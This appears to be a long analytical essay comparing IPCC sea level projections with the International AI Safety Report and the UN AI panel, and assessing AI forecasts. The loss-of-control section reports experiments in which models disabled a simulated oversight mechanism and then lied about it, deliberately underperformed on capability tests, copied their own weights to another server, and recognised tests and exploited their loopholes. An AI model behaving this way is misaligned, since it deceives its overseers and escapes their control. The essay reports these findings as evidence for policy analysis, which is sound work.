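The ice-sheet models of the early 2000s couldn't reproduce these changes. They left out the collapse of ice shelves and its effect on the glaciers behind them, and modellers struggled to describe the retreating edge mathematically. Scientists had long doubted that the models were reliable over periods shorter than tens of thousands of years. The IPCC's 2001 report had nevertheless called it very unlikely that rapid changes in the ice sheets would accelerate sea level rise this century.

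### How the IPCC built its 2007 range

The IPCC's 2007 summary gave a range of sea level rise for each of six emissions scenarios, comparing the 2090s with 1980–1999. The lowest range started at 18 cm and the highest ended at 59 cm. The underlying chapter (IPCC, 2007) breaks down the highest scenario as follows.

| Component | Contribution to sea level |
|---|---|
| Expansion of warmer seawater | 17 to 41 cm |
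| Glaciers and small ice caps | 8 to 17 cm |
| Greenland, surface melting and snowfall | 2 to 12 cm |
| Antarctica, surface melting and snowfall | −14 to −3 cm |
| Recent acceleration of ice flow, continuing unchanged | About 0 to 7 cm |
| **Total** | **26 to 59 cm** |
| Further ice flow if losses grow with temperature (not in the total) | −1 to 17 cm |

The ends of the ranges don't add up to the total because the errors are largely independent. At the midpoints, the two ice sheets together add only about 2 cm, since extra snowfall in Antarctica offsets most of the losses.

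The authors also tried two other assumptions about ice flow. If the recent acceleration faded over the following decades, the total would fall by 2 cm. If it grew in line with global temperature, the upper end would rise by 10 to 20 cm, depending on the scenario. They said they could not assess how likely any of the three assumptions was. According to the summary, "a basis in published literature is lacking" for the full effects of changes in ice flow. It added that larger values were possible, but the authors knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

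The literature did contain some estimates. The chapter includes a rough calculation for Antarctica that assumes all the exposed fast-flowing ice (270,000 square kilometres) thins by 2 m a year, as some of it already had. That would raise sea level by about 1.5 mm a year, which the authors called an indicative upper limit for this century. They also cited a study in which meltwater lubricates the base of Greenland's ice and adds as much as 20 cm to sea level by 2100, although observations of a nearby glacier didn't show the expected seasonal changes in speed.

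Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues write in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that the assessment's authors could have used the existing models with warnings, shown several simplified estimates side by side, or labelled their range a probable lower bound. They considered the simplified estimates but decided against them, partly because the work was new and had not yet passed peer review. Some of them later said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible at the time.

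Other IPCC authors did give numbers in the same assessment. The same summary included a best estimate for climate sensitivity, and Working Group II published a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) traces the decision through interviews and IPCC documents. It concludes that agreement on West Antarctica broke down mainly because of new observations, but that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made it harder to agree on an estimate. A different team might therefore have given a number.

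### A range that lost its caveat

Some news articles reported that the IPCC had cut its upper projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, and others reported a cut to 43 cm. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, called these statements incorrect. The 2001 projections ran to 2100, while the 2007 projections ran to the 2090s and treated uncertainties differently. According to a footnote in the 2007 summary, the ranges would otherwise have been similar. Readers could easily have thought that the danger had shrunk, even though scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets.

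*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) objects to the IPCC's emphasis on consensus as well as to the press coverage. It argues that this emphasis draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. In an extract that Grist reproduced, the paper points out that the IPCC's 2007 range looked narrower than the previous one just when observations had exposed the models' weaknesses. It suggests that the IPCC could have used empirical analysis for this century and expert elicitation for the longer term.

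Oppenheimer and colleagues compared the sea level case to ozone depletion. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out certain chemical reactions most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, discovered in 1985. To reduce the risk of such omissions, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed more short reports on particular dangers, written by small groups or even competing teams, and full assessments no more than once a decade.

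Solomon, Alley and three other IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the critics had made "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response* summarises their defence that the report had openly stated there was no consensus on how much rapid ice loss could add. The critics, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, answered in *Response* (2008) that "numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored". They said that people often cited the 59 cm maximum without any qualification.

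As its authors said, the IPCC had disclosed the gap, with the words "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" at the head of the column of numbers. But the critics were right about the effect, because the caveat gave journalists and planners no number to use in place of 59 cm. One chart, GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, avoided the problem by adding a lighter section to the top of the 2007 bar to represent the poorly quantified response of the ice sheets. The IPCC could have done the same with its own 10 to 20 cm illustration.

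Other scientists soon published higher projections. In March 2010, RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and six papers concluding that sea level could rise by more than 1 m by 2100. It reported only one notable exception, which its authors had withdrawn because of numerical errors. Several of the higher projections came from semi-empirical models, which extrapolate the past relationship between temperature and sea level without simulating the ice itself. These models provided the missing estimate, but only by assuming that this relationship would hold in a much warmer world.

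### Asking the ice-sheet experts

Bamber and Aspinall (2013) used expert elicitation in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*. They invited 26 leading experts, of whom 14 answered a survey in 2010 and 13 repeated it in 2012. The experts gave a median and a 90% range for each ice sheet, and Bamber and Aspinall combined the answers using Cooke's performance weights. They had only four test questions for setting the weights and would have liked more.

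The experts' pooled median estimate was that the ice sheets would be adding 5.4 mm a year to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To get a total for 2010 to 2100, Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would rise linearly from 0.9 mm a year, which gives a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm. The total therefore depends partly on an assumption the experts didn't make. Even so, 29 cm is far more than the roughly 2 cm implied by the IPCC's 2007 midpoints.

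The pooled numbers obscured a lot of disagreement among the experts. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal complained that the experts' opinions diverged strongly and that the original paper barely discussed this. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended their evaluation in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* and examined the alternative way of combining the answers. The original paper did report that the experts were undecided on one crucial point, whether recent ice loss was a long-term trend or natural variability. Their pooled probability of a trend was about 60% with equal weights and 50% with performance weights.

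In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with a more elaborate method. In early 2018, 22 experts attended two-day workshops in Washington and near London. They discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately, including 16 test questions. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, though few did.

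The experts also estimated how the different kinds of ice loss depend on each other. For example, if Greenland's glaciers speed up far more than expected, surface melting there may well be extreme too, because the same warming drives both. Accounting for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

| Elicitation | Assumed warming by 2100 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (rise since 2010) | 3.5°C | 29 cm | 10–84 cm |
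| 2019 (rise since 2000) | 2°C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| 2019 (rise since 2000) | 5°C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |

These figures cover only the ice sheets. The 2019 study also estimated total sea level rise, which includes contributions from seawater expansion, glaciers and water storage on land. For 5°C of warming, its median estimate was 111 cm, with a 90% range of 62 to 238 cm. It recommended that planners consider rises of more than 2 m this century.

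Only eight of the 22 experts received any weight, six from the Washington workshop and two from the one near London. The cut-off that gave the pooled panel its best score would have left only two experts with any weight. Bamber and colleagues chose a lower cut-off to keep both workshops represented, which made the ranges somewhat wider. Even in this carefully run elicitation, one expert at each workshop misunderstood some of the definitions or baseline values, so the organisers discarded the affected answers.

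More research had made the experts less certain. The IPCC's 2013 report accounted for ice flow and gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets' contribution under high emissions. On a comparable basis, the top of the 2019 study's likely range was almost three times as high. Bamber and colleagues suggest that scientists had learned more about how complicated ice sheets are, so a wider range could be a sign of progress.

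### A second projection beside the main one

In 2021 the IPCC included such high-end results but kept them out of its main range. Its main projections covered only processes that scientists could model with at least medium confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that these projections showed a rise by 2100 of 44 cm in a low-emissions scenario (likely range 32 to 61 cm) and 68 cm in a higher one (55 to 90 cm).

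A separate low-confidence projection covered the remaining processes, using the 2019 elicitation and contested Antarctic modelling by DeConto et al. (2021). Their model includes marine ice-cliff instability, the idea that cliffs exposed by the loss of an ice shelf may be too tall to support their own weight and may collapse one after another. Under very high emissions, the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence projection was 1.61 m. This is higher than the main projections above partly because it assumes higher emissions.

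This was a big improvement on 2007, because planners who needed to prepare for a bad outcome now had a number to work with. Readers who wanted only the better-supported processes could still use the main range. But the label is easy to misread, because "low confidence" refers to weak evidence, not a low probability. Readers also can't safely conclude that there is a 17% chance of more than 1.61 m, because the IPCC had little confidence in the distribution behind that figure. *How climate scientists communicate risk is still imperfect but shows improvement* (2023) describes a review of assessment reports since 1990 that reached a similar conclusion about how they communicate sea level risk in general.

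### Do assessments err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues see the 2007 decision as part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Criticism adds to this caution. In 1992, NASA scientists warned of a possible Arctic ozone hole. A warm late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the scientists of crying wolf. NASA then became more reluctant to publicise incomplete findings.

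The climate modeller James Hansen had made a similar argument about "scientific reticence". Hansen (2007) describes a court case in which a lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise by more than 1 m this century if emissions continued as usual. He couldn't immediately name one, although in private conversations he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested to Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's report.

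Sea level provides the best numerical support. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. A 2008 analysis that Brysse and colleagues cite compared three earlier reports with observations and found that sea level had risen faster than two of them had forecast.

The third, the IPCC's first report, projected too much sea level rise and too much warming. The temperature projections in the next three reports were in line with observations overall. The sea level comparison also covers only a short period, and according to the IPCC's 2007 chapter, natural variability can change the rate in a given decade by about 1 mm a year. Some of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite rely on much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Responding to the wider claim that scientists got climate change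 badly wrong, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg told Science Feedback that scientists' projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, instead attributes what happened with the ice sheets to overconfidence in the 2001 report and the IPCC's failure in 2007 to explain clearly what had changed. Trusting a model that lacks an important process can produce the same low number as excessive caution. Private estimates would help if authors were holding back, but a process missing from the model calls for other kinds of evidence. The elicitations don't settle which explanation is right, because the experts gave their higher numbers several years later, after seeing new observations.

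The evidence therefore supports the view that assessments tend to underestimate sea level rise, but not that they are too cautious in general. Observations can't yet show whether the 2007 range was too low. It implies an average rise of roughly 1.7 to 5.6 mm a year over the whole period, which includes the average of about 3 mm a year that Bamber and colleagues gave for the quarter century before their 2019 study. However, the rise was accelerating, and the dispute is mainly about what the ice sheets will do later this century.

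### What newer research implies for the upper tail

The highest estimates in the 2019 elicitation depend heavily on Antarctica. At 5°C of warming, Greenland accounts for about half of the ice sheets' mean contribution (33 of 67 cm), but in the worst tenth of outcomes, Antarctica accounts for 134 of 194 cm. Bamber and colleagues think the high values probably reflect recent studies, including work on ice-cliff instability.

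Later research has weakened the case for the fastest version of that process. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) describes high-resolution modelling that found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier highly unlikely this century. Lipscomb and two co-authors (2025) argue that an influential projection of rapid Antarctic retreat wasn't ready for use in planning. They want a diverse group of experts to judge whether the evidence for a new claim is strong enough before anyone relies on it, because planners who act on each striking result may have to reverse course.

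However, researchers who modelled the ocean beside West Antarctica's most vulnerable glaciers found that rapid change there is already unavoidable, as they describe in Skeptical Science's *Increasing melting of West Antarctic ice shelves may be unavoidable*. Ice shelves can therefore keep thinning, and glaciers can keep speeding up, even if tall cliffs don't collapse.

These findings suggest that the 95th percentile of 178 cm is probably too high, while the median needs less revision. The 2019 medians for Antarctica were already closer to a projection without ice-cliff instability than to one with it. It is hard to say how much lower the 95th percentile should be, because *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, a study of Antarctica, found that the extremes depend considerably on how analysts turn experts' answers into a probability distribution.

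Lipscomb's threshold makes sense for costly measures that can wait, but a planner who ignores a poorly understood process is in effect assuming that it will add nothing, as many readers of the 2007 range did. The main range may be enough for a sea wall that engineers can raise later, but the upper tail matters for a power station that has to stay dry for a century, even if the evidence for that tail is weak. Bamber and Aspinall asked their experts the same questions again after two years, and repeating the 2018 questions would show how much newer research has changed the experts' minds.

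## How the international AI reports handle evidence and disagreement

Scientists who assess AI for governments lack published projections for most of the dangers that governments ask about, whereas the IPCC's 2007 report lacked them for one component of sea level rise. AI models change faster than researchers can study their effects, and outsiders mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. Two international assessments are published under these conditions: the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Neither needs governments to approve its text, so both are freer than the IPCC to state a best estimate, but so far both have mostly reviewed the literature.

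### The rules of February 2024

The AI Safety Report originated at a summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three months later, the government set out the report's principles and procedures in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). These include several requirements that favour broad coverage, but each leaves a lot of room for judgement.

| Subject | Requirement | Left to judgement |
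|---|---|---|
| Topics | Comprehensive treatment of the capabilities and risks of the AI systems in scope | The chair sets the scope |
| Contributors | Experts with a breadth of views | The chair picks the writers and senior advisers |
| Sources | High-quality sources, with their limitations | The authors decide which unreviewed work is good enough |
| Disagreement among experts | A statement of where experts agree, and where and why they don't | The authors decide which views deserve space |
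| Disagreement about the text | An attempt at consensus, and a note of any remaining dissent | The chair decides the wording |

The rule on sources is looser than the IPCC's, which gives priority to peer-reviewed work. The UK government noted that some sources would not be peer-reviewed because the field moves fast, and it did not define "high-quality". The rule on expert disagreement is also looser. It lacks the IPCC's condition that a rival view must have significant scientific or technical support, so only the authors' judgement protects the report from false balance.

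The UN and the countries that attended the summit nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. When members disagree about the text, the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Panel members can't hold up a sentence until it changes, as IPCC delegates can. The wording therefore doesn't have to be acceptable to every country, but governments also have less reason to feel bound by it.

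These rules don't forbid a best estimate, even though they require neutrality on policy. The stated objective, "up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature", points towards a literature review, but the authors also have to evaluate the evidence. A chair with the final say over content could have taken that to include saying how likely a risk is.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

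The interim report appeared on schedule in May 2024. The Irish representative's complaint about its tone showed a weakness in the dissent rule, which doesn't require members to identify a passage or suggest an alternative.

The full report followed in January 2025. Shortly before that, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model did much better than earlier models on several hard tests. This came too late for the main text, so Yoshua Bengio, the chair, discussed it in a separate note. In October and November 2025 the team published two short "key updates", one on capabilities and their implications for risk and the other on safeguards. Such updates are much easier to produce when nearly 200 governments don't have to approve each one.

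Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February 2026. They used evidence published before December 2025, so the report was only two or three months behind the literature, but even that is a long time in this field. They reported that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. By July, the UN panel was giving a range of four to seven months. Task length grows about threefold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

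The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable AI systems. They left the wider issues to other assessments, including one by the UN panel, which had not yet met. The panel's July report covers bias, privacy and the environment, but has very little on copyright. Bengio and colleagues also state that their chapter on risks is not exhaustive, a step away from the comprehensive aim of 2024.

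They justify this focus with what they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, so they think a report can help most there. But a literature review has the least to offer in those areas because there are few studies to review.

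The new edition partly makes up for this with outside estimates. It includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record), and scenarios from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026). The forecasts are numerical, but they cover things that are easy to measure, such as scores on a mathematics test or AI's share of US electricity use. Governments presumably care more about the chance of a serious cyberattack or an engineered pandemic.

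It is also unclear whose judgement the report represents. Under the 2024 rules, the chair had the final say on wording. In the 2026 edition, the writing team jointly has "full discretion" under the chair's leadership, and the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations provided only technical feedback. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor. That is reasonable for a review, which describes other people's findings, but a best estimate has to represent someone's own judgement.

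Companies also influence the text, though only through comments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of a report that assesses their products. Consulting them makes sense because they know things nobody else does. The IPCC deals with interested reviewers by publishing their comments with the authors' replies. Bengio and colleagues say only that the writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate".

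### Four scenarios without probabilities

The OECD scenarios describe what AI might be able to do in 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How the world gets there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Current methods reach fundamental limits, or investment falls sharply | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
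| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct errors, but are poor at learning new skills | Larger training runs still help, but less than before | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks under high-level direction | Computing power and data keep growing, and new algorithms fix some weaknesses | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
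| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and revise their own strategies | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but don't give any of them a probability. "Plausible" has no fixed meaning here, unlike "likely" in an IPCC report. The word would fit whether each scenario had a 25% chance or the chances were 2%, 8%, 60% and 30%. Because the scenarios get similar amounts of space, many readers will probably assume they are about equally likely.

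Other parts of the same chapter suggest that the scenarios aren't equally likely. The chapter concludes that shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stop the growth of computing power before 2030 if investment continues, which makes a stall less likely. It also cites a pilot study that bears directly on the fourth scenario. Asked whether six years of AI progress could soon happen in two, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% and superforecasters 8%. But the chapter doesn't use this evidence to weigh the scenarios against each other, and says there is little expert consensus on which is most likely.

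One possible reason is that nobody felt able to make a good estimate. Pathak (2026) writes in a newspaper column, *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*, that the experts behind the OECD paper had low confidence in their ability to predict anything with certainty. That would justify wide bounds, such as 10% to 40% for a scenario, but not giving no indication of likelihood, since even very uncertain experts may agree that one outcome is several times more likely than another.

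It will also be hard to tell which scenario is coming true. If the trend in software tasks continues, Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems to complete tasks that take several days by 2030, with a success rate of 80%. In the "Progress continues" scenario, they complete month-long tasks, but the scenario doesn't give a success rate, so it may assume faster progress than the trend implies, or lower reliability.

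The scenarios also do not provide independent support for the rest of the report. The OECD authors say they benefited greatly from input from the report's writing team. Seven of the nine external experts they thank by name also worked on the report, Bengio as its chair and the other six as senior advisers.

A policymaker can still use the scenarios to test a plan. A government could ask whether its school curriculum or cyber defences would work in all four, and fix whatever fails in any of them. Bengio recommended this approach at the launch of the UN report in July, telling reporters that decisions need to be robust to whichever scenario happens, according to a UN transcript.

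Choosing measures that work in every scenario makes sense when they are cheap, but some measures are useful only if progress accelerates. To decide whether such a measure is worth its cost, a government needs at least a rough probability of acceleration, and the word "plausible" doesn't provide one. At the launch, Bengio went slightly further than the report had in February, saying there was no evidence that AI had reached a plateau, though companies' progress might stall the following month. The four scenarios would have been much more useful if the report had roughly ranked their likelihood in this way and given reasons.

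### How the report words loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider them likely enough to merit attention given how severe the harm could be.

These positions are compatible. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might call it implausible and also believe that a 1% chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of attention. The summary therefore leaves open how much the experts disagree about the probability, and how much about the right response to a small chance of enormous harm.

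The longer discussion is clearer. Some sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both are factual claims that later evidence could undermine. The authors cite six works for the view that an outcome as extreme as extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. They don't say how many researchers hold each view, and the number of works cited doesn't indicate this.

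They do explain what the disagreement is about, as the 2024 rules require. Loss of control would take three things: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. On capabilities, the evidence comes mainly from experiments:

- A model that had instructions to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what it had done.
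- Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.
- A model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server.
- On long tasks, agents lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.
- Models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks they would need to rent computing power for copies of themselves.

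The authors conclude from this that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". This is a best estimate, though only about the present, and they don't attribute it to "some experts" or rate their confidence in it.

It is hard to tell how much confidence this conclusion deserves, because the same report warns that tests are becoming less reliable. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The conclusion was probably right for the systems of late 2025, because agents also failed at long tasks in ordinary use, where customers had strong reasons to get the best performance from them. But the IPCC's scales would have required the authors to show how far the problem with tests had lowered their confidence. The conclusion also needs rechecking with each new generation of models, particularly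 as agents get better at long tasks.

Policymakers can get a useful list of warning signs from this section. If agents stop losing track of long tasks, or start getting past identity checks, one of the main reasons for reassurance will have weakened. But the section doesn't give policymakers a probability, a date or the balance of expert opinion. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the likelihood, nature and timing of this risk "unusually ambiguous".

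The three conditions could nevertheless support an estimate:

- P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

In an invented example, one expert might put these probabilities at 80%, 50% and 50%, for 20% overall, while another puts them at 80%, 5% and 50%, for 2%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the second probability, whether capable systems would tend to act harmfully. Estimates like these would show governments how large the disagreement is and what research might reduce it. The report describes the possible sources of disagreement in prose but does not identify which matters most.

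### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created its own panel on August 26, 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the 40 members three-year terms and allows no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Their main task is to write an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that synthesises and analyses existing research. They can also write thematic briefs.

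The mandate excludes military AI. The panel interprets this exclusion as covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, as far as it concerns the military domain. Even if the panel did estimate the overall risk of a catastrophe, its estimate would leave out part of that risk.

The UN General Assembly asked for independence, rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation, but did not specify working methods. Its resolution has no equivalent of the UK government's rules on sources, expert disagreement or dissent. Candidates do have to disclose conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so if appointed.

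Governments have more influence over who sits on the panel than over what it writes. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General considered governments' nominations and recommended 40 of the applicants, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The panel's findings do not need UN review or approval.

The United Nations also describes the panel as an "early-warning system". This fits poorly with a mandate to synthesise existing research, because an early warning concerns something that hasn't happened yet and that researchers may not have studied much. The IPCC faced the same problem with the ice sheets in 2007.

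### A preliminary report in three months

The panel first met on March 3, 2026 and released its preliminary report on July 1. According to the United Nations, the members held one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 virtual meetings. The description of this process mentions no outside review, and the panel calls the report a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

The report shows signs of haste in places. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, the baseline is 1940, and the data are explicitly for the United States. The numerical differences are trivial, but someone who read only the summary would think the figure was global. Reviewers would probably have caught these discrepancies.

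The panel doesn't claim to be comprehensive. It covers seven domains, from science and health to human rights and child safety, but only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks within them. It doesn't explain how it decided what was pressing. A pressing issue is presumably one that is likely, harmful or urgent, so the members must have made some of the judgements that a best estimate would make explicit.

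### Where the UN panel reports disagreement

The United Nations panel says its task includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It does this best in economics, where it sets out forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude. They range from a gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which full automation raises output tenfold while wages fall sharply. For a central figure, the panel uses the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, which is about 1.2% a year by 2030 for the United States. It is borrowing a best estimate here, much as Bengio and colleagues did.

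The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include growth from all other causes. If the footnote is right, the survey's respondents were far less optimistic about AI than the main text implies.

The United Nations panel describes disagreement more convincingly than it explains it. It reports a relative employment decline of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Denmark, and presents this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the gap could also come from comparing different groups, since the American figure covers only young workers and the panel mentions no such limit for the Danish data.

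Bengio and the report also explain economists' disagreement differently. The co-chair told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they expect AI to develop differently, according to the United Nations transcript. But the footnote on the survey says the vast majority of the disagreement remains when experts assume the same rate of AI progress, and that this disagreement is about how labour markets will absorb the technology. If Bengio is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would resolve much of the disagreement, whereas the survey suggests that governments would learn more from research on labour markets.

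The panel reports no disagreement about loss of control. It states that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more agency, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The passage doesn't mention experts who consider such scenarios implausible, although the panel cites the AI Safety Report, which does mention them. Perhaps none of the 40 members holds that view, or those who do accepted the wording. The phrase "broad consensus" fits either case. Agreement among the members doesn't show that the wider field agrees, and a government that read only the UN report would think the question less contested than it is.

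Governments should also be careful about treating agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation, because where they agree, they often draw on the same evidence and partly on the same people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report. The panel took the idea of an evidence dilemma from that report and cites the report on several other points.

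### Confidence and the plans for 2027

The UN panel doesn't use calibrated language, so its warning of catastrophic outcomes gives no idea of how likely they are. Instead of rating individual findings, the panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- macroeconomic effects and productivity
- the labour market
- malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors
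- the environment
- the global AI supply chain
- the effectiveness of governance instruments
- effects on individuals and societies

This list is useful to anyone who funds research. But each rating covers a whole topic, which can include both strong and weak findings. On biological weapons, for example, the United Nations writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A reader can't tell how strong those studies are or whether most experts accept them. The IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement would show both. They require no forecasts, so they would fit the panel's current mandate.

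In a press release, the United Nations (2026) promises the panel's "first comprehensive report in 2027". The panel will present it to governments at a meeting in New York. Before then, it plans to update the preliminary report, consult more scientists, and write briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work. None of the next steps listed in the press release concerns how to rate confidence or record dissent.

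In the session that begins in September 2027, the UN General Assembly will review a wider agreement on digital cooperation and may decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. Members who want the panel to survive therefore have a reason to avoid numbers that powerful governments would dislike. A thematic brief would be a safer place to try out a best estimate than the annual report, because it could cover one narrow question and the panel could drop the method if it didn't work.

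## How accurate expert estimates about AI have been

A panel's best estimate is worth publishing only if the panel's members are reasonably good at estimating. AI experts have made many forecasts that anyone can check a year or two later, such as forecasts of test scores and revenues. They have mostly been right about the direction of progress but have underestimated its speed. They have also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but nobody can check those estimates in time to use the result.

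### A forecast about mathematics

The 2026 AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) includes a forecast that can already be checked. Experts gave even odds that AI models would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

These experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 and questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The organisers put many of the same questions to members of the public.

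AI models soon exceeded both numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026 (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, 2026), and by September the best score was 94% (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). If the test had stayed the same, AI would have passed the experts' 2030 level more than three years early.

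However, Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, released a new version of the test on June 12, 2026 to fix errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The experts had made their forecasts in 2025, when only the old version existed.

Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main part of the old test and removed 5, leaving 172 without known errors. A model that solved 94% of those and failed all the flawed ones would have scored only 54%. This is the worst case, since some of the errors may not have affected the answer. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, about a third of the problems had fatal errors, which would put the score at about 63%. On the old test, AI would therefore have reached roughly the level experts forecast for 2027 by September 2026, and even a perfect model might have fallen short of the level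 they forecast for 2030.

The experts still underestimated what AI could do, but the simple comparison exaggerates their error. The flawed problems also misled them about the starting point. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the best score on a single run in October 2025 was 29%, which could have meant about 50% of the sound problems. Bengio and colleagues made a smaller mistake by calling the problems "undergraduate-level", when the main part goes up to problems for advanced graduate students. A panel that publishes a forecast like this should name the version of the test and explain what happens to the forecast if the test is revised.

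### The wider record

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results on five tests at the end of 2025. The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two others, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

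Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panellist, looked at a wider set of forecasts. The table combines some of them with Epoch AI's results and LEAP's 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
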